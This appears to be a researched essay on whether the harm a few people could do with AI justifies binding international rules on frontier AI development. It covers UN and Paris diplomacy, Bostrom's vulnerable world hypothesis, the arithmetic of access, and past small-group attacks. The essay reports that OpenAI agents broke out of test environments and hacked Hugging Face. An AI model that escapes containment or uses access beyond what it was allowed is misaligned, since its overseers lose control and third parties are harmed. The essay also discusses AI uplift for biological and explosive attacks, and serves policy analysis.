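# Does the harm a few people could do with AI justify binding international rules on frontier AI development?

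## The question and the terms it turns on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, which can now write software, find security flaws and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. Some governments, scientists and company heads fear that such models could let a few people do harm on a scale that once took a state, such as starting an engineered epidemic or cutting off a country's power supply. Some of them conclude that states should bind themselves under international law to rules on frontier AI development. Others doubt the danger, think milder measures would deal with it, or expect the rules to fail. The question is whether the harm a few people could do justifies the rules.

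Governments are debating this question in late 2026. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that AI poses three risks: people could lose control of autonomous systems, rogue actors could use AI to make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI could cause wide political, social and economic disruption (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He said countries need shared rules, possibly in the form of a UN convention, because these risks cross borders. He did not ask for a halt to development, which he thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had already made unachievable. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security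 Council* (2026). These speeches are good evidence of what worries governments, but they don't show how likely the harms are.

### Malicious actors and reckless developers

The argument concerns malicious actors, who intend large-scale harm and use AI to achieve it, and reckless developers, who intend no harm but build, test or release systems without adequate safeguards. Malicious actors are responsible for Balakrishnan's second risk, misuse, while his first, loss of control, would most likely begin with a reckless developer. His third risk requires neither kind of person and is not part of the argument. The two categories of risk overlap, since a developer who releases a powerful model without safeguards may also be giving a malicious actor the tool.

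A malicious actor will not obey a rule, so the rule can only hinder them through someone else, usually the company that runs the model or the firm that rents out the chips, which must deny them access or make the model refuse. A reckless developer creates the danger itself and is also the one that has to comply. It has money, staff and a reputation to lose, so inspections and fines can have some influence on it.

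A rule that prevents deliberate misuse may not prevent harm from AI agents acting on their own, and vice versa. Requiring every company to check its customers' identities and block dangerous requests would hinder a malicious customer, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Conversely, a developer could follow strict rules on containment during tests and then sell access to someone who wants to start an epidemic.

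The argument about harm by "a few people" also covers a reckless company with thousands of employees, because a few of them can decide to train, test or release a model while everyone else bears the risk.

### From chips to users

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer starts with more or less random values. Thousands of specialised chips then process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the numbers a little at each step so that the model predicts the data better. This can take months, and the cost of the chips and electricity is one reason so few organisations do it at the frontier. Further training prepares the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and decline certain requests. The developer tests the model along the way, and often uses it inside the company before anyone outside has seen it.

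The company can then release the model in two ways. It may offer the model as a service, keeping the weights on computers it controls while users send requests over the internet. This lets the company watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Or it may publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter such an open-weight model, and no one can recall it. They may also remove the safeguards, a risk that the signatories of a declaration in Paris acknowledged in November 2026. The signatories also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety work. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets much the same freedom.

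A rule could apply at any of five points on this path.

| Point | What a rule might require | Effect on malicious actors | Effect on reckless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers and data centres report or refuse very large orders | Makes it hard to train a frontier model of their own; leaves them free to use someone else's | Makes large projects hard to hide |
| Training | Developers need a licence above a set amount of computation | Indirect: fewer dangerous models exist to misuse | Direct |
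| Testing | Developers contain the model, let outsiders evaluate it and keep a working shutdown | Indirect: tests may reveal dangerous abilities before release | Direct |
| Release | Developers hold back a model, or its weights, until it passes tests | Denies them the tool, if every capable developer complies | Direct, but too late for accidents in training or testing |
| Use | Companies check customers and block dangerous requests | Direct for services; almost none for open weights | None for accidents before release |

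Rules on development cover training, testing and the decision to release. Rules on chips mostly help enforce the rules on development. Rules on use are closer to an alternative, because someone who thinks they would be enough has little reason to want the others.

### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is an obligation under international law that a state has accepted or is subject to. States usually create one by treaty, which binds only the states that consent to it. Binding rules can also come from custom, which grows out of what states do over time in the belief that the law requires it. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that Balakrishnan appealed to custom in the same speech, on the right of ships to pass through straits. But states have had little time to form settled practices on frontier AI.

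Binding international rules depend heavily on states' consent, as UN talks on autonomous weapons showed when they ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Weapons that choose and attack targets without human control are a different subject from frontier AI, but the legal position is similar. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The forum decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states could block the proposal. The members agreed instead to work on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The willing countries could still write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the objectors. Similarly, a treaty on frontier AI without the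 United States and China would not bind the two governments that matter most, and it would affect their companies only if those companies wanted to do business in the member countries.

The Security Council offers another route to binding rules, though for now a mostly theoretical one. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can bind a state that never accepted the particular rule. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws to stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. France has tried to bring frontier AI within the Council's remit, arguing at a meeting on 23 September 2026 that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends) easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That meeting was a briefing, which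 creates no obligations, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. One of them is the United States, whose representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Both routes bind states, but companies train the models. A government that has accepted a binding rule must therefore turn it into national law, usually with a statute and a regulator that can inspect, license or fine. This can fail if parliament delays the statute, the regulator lacks engineers, or the government goes easy on a company it regards as a national champion. The European Union needs fewer steps because its AI Act applies to companies directly. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, count that act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on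 AI and human rights as the first binding initiatives on AI. They followed many non-binding texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the AI safety summits.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a state or company has no legal duty to keep. One example is the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed, according to the list that the Government of the Netherlands published with the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised, among other things, to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Many laws require less than this, but a company that breaks the promise breaks no law unless its own country already requires the same thing. The French group CeSIA objected that the text cannot be enforced,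 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

The words "mandatory" and "binding" can mislead in these texts. On 21 September 2026 more than 20 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Garekar described it as a call for binding international oversight, but the statement does not use the word "binding" or specify who would make the testing mandatory. As the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement itself does not oblige anyone to test anything.

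Binding rules can also be weak. A framework convention, the kind of treaty Balakrishnan mentioned, first sets general duties and creates institutions, and leaves detailed limits to later protocols. States may join the convention and never agree on the protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour such a convention for AI but warn that many earlier ones proved ineffective. They want it to include specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree.

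### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a government restricts a freedom for a public good. They ask whether the restriction serves its aim, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the burden. The test suits this subject because people must name a particular rule to apply it. For example, compulsory outside testing of AI models might pass even if a ban on large training runs would fail.

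A licence for training runs above a certain size, for example, serves its aim only if the dangerous abilities come from large runs and developers cannot escape the rule by moving abroad. Even then, it fails the second question if a narrower measure, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA, would protect people equally well. The third question is whether the remaining gain outweighs delayed medicines, lost research and the power the licensing authority would acquire. Politicians disagree about that balance. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that rules give people the confidence to move faster. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

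Some rough arithmetic connects the last two questions. Let H be the harm from a catastrophe, p₀ its yearly probability under the best milder measure, p₁ its yearly probability under the binding rule, and C the extra yearly cost of the binding rule, in the same units as H. The rule is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C.

As an invented example, if a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and a binding rule cuts its yearly probability from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, the rule saves 10,000 lives a year on average. If a milder measure had already lowered the probability to 0.11 per cent, the rule would save only 1,000. Anyone can make the rule's burdens look small by assuming a large enough harm, so the dispute is really about the probabilities with and without the rule, and nobody has measured either.

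### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for binding rules runs as follows.

1. A small actor, meaning an individual or small group without the resources of a state, could cause harm on a scale that once took a state.
2. Frontier AI makes this considerably more likely, because it lets malicious actors do harmful things that they could not do with other available tools.
3. A single reckless developer could also expose everyone to such harm, without intending it.
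4. Voluntary commitments and separate national laws will not contain these dangers, because the harm crosses borders and the least careful country or company sets the level of risk for the rest.
5. States could agree on binding rules for the development of frontier AI, and could enforce them well enough to lower the risk.
6. No milder or narrower measure would lower it as much.
7. The reduction in risk is worth what the rules would cost.
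8. Therefore states should adopt binding international rules on frontier AI development.

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion by denying that the rules would work, that they are necessary or that they are worth their downsides. The argument needs only one of the claims about malicious actors and reckless developers, but the two call for different rules. Rules on training and testing may be enough if the danger comes only from reckless developers, and a model that has passed its tests could then be made available to anyone. If the danger comes only from malicious actors, the rules would need to control release and access, and much of what happens inside a laboratory before then could stay as it is, provided that nobody steals the weights.

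## Why a few capable people could be enough

If enough people have the means to do something terrible, one of them will probably want to do it. The argument for binding rules starts from the claim that a few people could cause harm on a scale that once took a state, and that claim relies more on this idea than on any particular weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a theory in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starting from the observation that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

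In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, Szilard might keep quiet, but other scientists would soon have the same idea. The government might close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and any one of them who thought the ban was a mistake could publish the secret. This would be a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people decides for all of them because any one can act alone. The police might confiscate glass and batteries, but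 people would hide some. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities, even though people in this scenario are no worse than real people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation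 he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion today, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors.
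- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in this condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks this might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. His other types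 of vulnerability involve states with reasons to strike first, large numbers of people who each do a little damage, and accidents.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies, which include surveillance of whole populations. His Type-1 examples come from physics and biology, so by themselves they are not evidence that AI is a black ball.

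### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has a chance p, every year, of trying and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used the same formula to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can end it. The table below sets p at one in a million and then halves it. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured p.

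| People with the means (N) | Risk in one year | Same, with p halved | Risk over ten years | Same, with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

When N times p is small, the yearly risk is roughly N times p, so halving p halves the risk. Halving p helps less as N times p approaches one. With a million people, it cuts the yearly risk only from 63 to 39 per cent, and over ten years it barely changes the chance of at least one catastrophe. That is because several people would each have caused one by then, so even if half of them lost interest, the rest would still be enough to cause one.

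Bostrom expects even less from a change in motives. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. The number might be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities span four orders of magnitude, the chance that the required number falls within it is about 7.5 per cent.

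N and p matter equally in the formula, so dividing the number of people with access by a thousand does as much good as making each of them a thousand times less dangerous. Concentrating on access is more practical because nobody knows how to make a million strangers a thousand times less murderous. But a weapon that requires a rare material, a special laboratory or ten years of training may easily be out of reach for all but one in a thousand of the people who could otherwise use it. If an invention removes that requirement, N can jump within a few years, even though human motives change little.

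Sotos tried to estimate N. For nuclear weapons he counted two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he searched a medical database and found almost 180,000 people who had authored five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that, with p at one in a million, civilization would last a median of 3.8 years if N were that large and 251 years if N were 2,755.

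The figure of 3.8 years is alarming mainly because it depends on assuming that everyone Sotos counted could end civilization. Someone who has published on genetics cannot necessarily do that, and Sotos was counting people who might be able to use a technique that nobody has yet described. If all of them had had the means since 2017, and p had been one in a million, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a catastrophe would have been about one in five. The absence of a catastrophe since 2017 is therefore some evidence against those numbers, though not very strong.

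### Shared doubts and imitators

The formula assumes that people act independently and all have the same p. In reality p varies from person to person, and Sotos points out that for a given average p, this variation makes the risk somewhat higher. In the extreme case, someone acquires the skill in order to use it, and that person's p is close to one.

A different kind of dependence lowers the risk. The biggest doubt about a new weapon is often whether it would work at all, and that doubt applies to everyone at once. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or, because the weapon does not work, zero. The average is still one in a million, but with a million people the yearly risk falls from 63 to 43 per cent, and the ten-year risk is about 50 per cent instead of a near certainty. The near certainties in the table therefore apply only to a technology known to work.

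One attempt can also change the likelihood of others. Bostrom expects a first attack to attract imitators by making the idea familiar. But a failed attempt could frighten governments into restricting access, which would lower N. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

### Skill, intent and accomplices

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the people who could cause a catastrophe have so far mostly not wanted to. He thinks that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will end this protection by giving an unstable loner the skills of a trained virologist.

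In an invented example, 1,000 experts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing mass harm in a given year, so the total risk is 0.01 per cent a year. If the means then spread to a million ordinary people, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the number of people rises a thousandfold and each person's chance rises tenfold. The expected number of such events a year (N times p) therefore rises ten thousandfold.

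But the same person can have both expertise and murderous intent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's caveat that there is evidence many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, experts were never quite as safe as his argument suggests, and wider access would change less. The objection Amodei considers strongest is that most people who want to kill at random are disturbed and unpredictable, and may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding every step. They may also dislike a weapon that they cannot aim and that could infect them. In that case, p would be much lower among the newcomers than a count of angry people suggests. Amodei thinks this is weak protection, because motives can change and committed terrorists are often willing to work for a long time. He is probably right that nobody should rely on it, but far more people may have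 access than would use it to attack.

The need for accomplices is a stronger protection. In *Existential Terrorism*, a peer-reviewed analysis, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine how small a group could end humanity. They accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to. But they find that this would currently be much harder for one person than for a group of at least several people, and that in most cases all the group's members would have to share the goal. Family loyalty or a taste for thrills may draw people into ordinary terrorism, but is unlikely to draw them into destroying the world. That leaves shared ideology, and only a few ideologies support such a goal. Some hold that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, others that humanity must disappear for the sake of the rest of nature. A further idea is that ending all life would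 be the kindest way to end suffering, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

A catastrophic attack is much less likely if it needs a group. Suppose that a million people have the skill for one and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to carry it out in any year. The chance that at least one is willing is 63 per cent, as before. The chance that at least five are willing is about 0.4 per cent, and those five would still have to find one another. This calculation understates the risk from groups that recruit believers first and train them afterwards, or whose leaders hide the purpose from some of the members. Still, needing even a few willing experts removes most of the danger. A technology that could do the work of the missing accomplices would bring much of it back, and Kallenborn and Ackerman name AI as one of the advances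 that may lower the barriers considerably.

### How bad one success would be

The formula gives the chance of at least one success, which is the right measure only if one success is a catastrophe. In Bostrom's scenario of easy nuclear weapons, devastating civilization takes hundreds of attackers who each destroy a city. For attacks with limited effects, halving p also halves the expected number of deaths, however many people have access. The pessimistic result about motives therefore applies in full only where a single use could kill enormous numbers of people.

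According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves to threaten humanity's survival, because organisms multiply and spread on their own. The disease would still have to overcome natural limits and the public health response, and experts disagree about whether advances in biotechnology will remove those obstacles. Stealing a nuclear weapon or two would not be enough, so a group would have to trick nuclear states into attacking each other, which might work only during a severe crisis. Terrorists with modest abilities could also sabotage a defence against some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, but only if that disaster was already on its way.

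Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because doing so would probably take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even a state-backed one. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the fear, but their threshold is human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. A nuclear bomb in New York would fall well short of it, and they have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass deaths. An attack that killed ten million people would not meet their threshold for existential harm or Bostrom's for devastation, but preventing it could still justify a binding rule.

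Better defences could reduce the harm. Sotos treats them as lowering N, since people whose weapon no longer works have lost the means. He warns, though, that a defence against a disease has to exist in practice, not just in principle. Doctors would have to detect the attack and identify the agent, and then someone would have to develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy, possibly billions of doses, before the disease took hold.

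### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson objected to this line of thought in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People in the technology industry kept warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

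This is a good answer to anyone who thinks small actors have been growing steadily more dangerous, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery. In his imagined world, the damage one person could do would have shown no increase until someone made that discovery. But if his hypothesis fits any history at all, history cannot support it either, so his supporters have to name a particular technology and show that it gives small actors the means to do great harm. All three critics wrote in 2018 or earlier, so they could not have taken current AI models into account.

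Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". We can imagine extreme but unlikely disasters that more government would prevent and others that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. This is a warning against basing binding rules on the worst scenario anyone can imagine.

### Who the apocalyptic residual are

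Bostrom says little about the people in the apocalyptic residual. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also writes on risks to civilization, argues in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (2025) that they are a changing group, like the richest one per cent, rather than a fixed list. He thinks the useful question is what makes someone join it, and he suspects that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, deradicalisation programmes could shrink the residual, and mass surveillance could enlarge it if the surveillance drifted towards totalitarian rule.

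The evidence for this is thin. A fictional character can illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how common it is, and Ćirković himself asks for further research. If a million people had the means to cause a catastrophe alone, the arithmetic would also limit what deradicalisation could achieve. It could achieve much more while few people have access. Bostrom agrees that if only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory could use a dangerous technique, screening job applicants could noticeably lower the risk during the first few years.

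Ćirković also thinks that even a Type-1 catastrophe would probably require some minimum number of people working together, a point that deserves more weight than he gives it. In the example above, where an attack takes at least five willing experts out of a million, halving the share who are willing cuts the chance of finding five from about 0.4 per cent to 0.02 per cent, a twentyfold reduction. The same change would cut the risk from a lone attacker by less than half. The case for concentrating on access and largely ignoring motives is therefore strongest if one person is enough. If an attack takes a team, police work, deradicalisation and informers can still greatly reduce the risk.

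### Many users and few developers

Despite these objections, the core of the argument holds as a conditional claim. If a technology let one person cause a catastrophe, and very many people had access to it, a catastrophe would be likely even if almost all of them were harmless. This does not depend on the figure of one in a million. Sotos calculates that with a million people, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require a p of less than one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature. But the objections leave no basis for confidence about the actual yearly risk, because N might be zero for the worst catastrophes and a successful attack might do far less harm than its planner hoped.

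The same formula gives a different result for reckless developers, whom it also covers because Sotos includes accidents and incompetence in p. Only a small number of companies can build a frontier model. If ten companies each had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent a year. If each company halved its own risk, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent. With so few companies, reducing each one's risk reduces the total almost proportionally. An inspector can also find all ten companies, which would be impossible with a million users.

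## What small groups have managed without AI

To judge what AI adds to a small group's abilities, we need to know what such groups could do without it. A few have tried to poison or infect large numbers of people, and at least one person has disrupted computers worldwide. The deadliest of the best-known attempts, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, killed about 20 people.

### The Rajneeshee food poisoning

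In 1984, followers of the Indian spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh wanted to take over the government of Wasco County, Oregon. About 2,500 of them lived in a commune there, but the other voters heavily outnumbered them. Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, decided to make their opponents too ill to vote. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025), she gave the job to a nurse who ran the commune's medical company. The nurse had a small laboratory and supplies she could buy legally, and only a few members knew of the plan. That September, teams contaminated food with salmonella in ten restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people. The attack made 751 people ill, some severely, but nobody died.

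The toll stayed low mainly because the group wasn't trying to kill and used a bacterium that rarely causes death. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that the group wanted to incapacitate people for a short time. It lost the election, but it escaped suspicion for months because investigators first blamed poor food handling. Members confessed only the following year, when the commune was collapsing. A nurse and a few helpers could therefore make hundreds of people ill and nearly get away with it, but that falls well short of being able to kill hundreds.

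### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the world was about to end, that only his followers would survive and that they should hasten the end. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, roughly a dozen people from Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks.

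In 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. Several members accidentally breathed in what they had made and stayed healthy. Most likely, the cult never obtained a harmful organism. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with one, because its members would have struggled to grow the organism, would almost certainly have exposed themselves and had no effective way to spread it.

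The head of the cult's biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary whose team interviewed cult members, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The cult's programmes also suffered because leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and because the cult shelved the work several times for fear of police raids. Yet the police were slow to investigate. After one release, neighbours complained of a foul smell and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the Tokyo subway.

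The cult carried out that attack in March 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. The attack killed 13 people, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, and poisoned almost 6,000, according to the nonproliferation-elearning.eu online course *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*. CNAS counts 20 deaths from this attack and an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto combined. Sarin does not spread from person to person as an infection can, so the toll depended on how much the cult could make and deliver.

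### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media organisations and the US Senate. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself two years earlier, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes an independent review of the science, which found genetic similarities between the posted spores and those in a flask in Ivins's laboratory. This fitted the FBI's account, but the reviewers could not rule out other sources and took no position on his guilt. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone.

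Anthrax does not pass between people, and *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* credits prompt antibiotic treatment and decontamination with preventing further cases. The letters also set off hoaxes and copycat crimes that overwhelmed testing laboratories. This partly supports Bostrom's expectation that a first attack attracts imitators, though none of the later attempts was nearly as deadly.

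If the Justice Department is right, Ivins alone killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum's leaders did, even though they had a fortune and thousands of followers. He had professional training, permission to work with the organism, and a job in a government laboratory. His ability to carry out the attack would have depended on both his knowledge and his workplace. Advice from an AI might give an outsider some of that knowledge, but it would not provide access to the laboratory.

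### The Love Bug

In May 2000 Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, released the Love Bug, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines). He wanted to steal passwords to go online without paying, and he says he never meant the worm to spread worldwide, according to the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*. The worm arrived as an e-mail attachment that looked like a love letter, then sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) gives estimates of 47 million infected computers in one day and at least $6 billion in damage. Both figures are rough, since nobody could count the machines or the lost working hours exactly.

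The worm affected most US government agencies. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, describes how some lost files and many spent long hours restoring their e-mail. The agencies recovered, but the computer scientist Peter Neumann warned Congress that the damage "could easily have been much greater", according to Science News. It wasn't greater mainly because de Guzman only wanted free internet access.

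Aum failed at production and delivery, but de Guzman needed almost no effort for either because his victims' own computers copied and sent the worm. He reached far more people than the cult did, with no organisation and hardly any money. He was also closer to a reckless developer than to a malicious actor, since he lost control of something he had built for a petty crime.

### Where the obstacles lay

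Neither the will to attack nor money explains who succeeded in the biological cases. Aum had the most of both but killed nobody with a biological weapon. It had too little practical skill, so it failed at production and would probably have failed at delivery. The Rajneeshees avoided most of the difficulty by choosing a much milder agent and putting it directly into food. The sender of the anthrax letters, if it was Ivins, had learned the skills at work.

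States have had trouble with delivery too. Japan's Unit 731, which had more than 10,000 employees, spread disease in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the casualties run from tens of thousands to 400,000, but the unit's leaders never developed a delivery system that satisfied them, Turner and colleagues write. Harm on this scale once required a state, and it is thousands of times greater than anything a small group has done with a biological weapon.

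Plotters also risk discovery. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had reportedly produced the poison ricin, after his online purchases and information from a hotline drew their attention, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu. The Rajneeshee and Aum cases show that police do not always notice in time.

Few terrorists have tried to use biological weapons. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, and Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that such attacks make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks. Either few people have the means (a small N, in Sotos's formula) or hardly any of those who do are interested (a small p). The difference matters because AI could raise N. But the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, since some people may have lost interest because they expected to fail.

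### Whether biological weapons are easy to make

On a sceptical reading of this record, biological weapons are a poor choice for a small group. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls them "easy to create, but hard to use". He argues that they are unpredictable and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. In his view, AI may help people design more sophisticated weapons, but it doesn't remove these difficulties or give anyone a better reason to use one. He adds that nobody has ever used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car.

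That last claim is wrong because it leaves out the anthrax letters, which killed five people, and Japan's attacks in China. The deadly attack on the Tokyo subway was chemical. Aum also tried to use a toxin at a subway station in 1993 but failed. Lewis may have meant that attempt, but then his list includes one failure and omits the attacks that killed people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) counts 18 confirmed or possible cases of state use between 1915 and 2000.

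Lewis's broader point is partly right. Delivery has been hard for cults and armies alike, and most attackers would rather not infect themselves. But that danger did not deter Aum's leaders, and the cult seems to have failed at a step before delivery. Bleek considers obtaining a suitable agent the greatest hurdle and delivery the second. The record therefore suggests that a mild agent is easy to make, but a deadly one is hard to make and to use. This weakens Lewis's conclusion about AI. Because a deadly weapon is hard to make, help with making one could matter a good deal, whereas it would change little if the task were already easy. The attacker would still have to deliver the weapon.

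### Guns and bombs

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks AI companies are worrying too much about the wrong attacks. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense, he argues that terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve conventional attacks. They already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and AI could help them overcome the incompetence or bad logistics that makes many of their plots fail. He cites a guide to AI tools that ISIS has circulated among its supporters, and a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas that law enforcement described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

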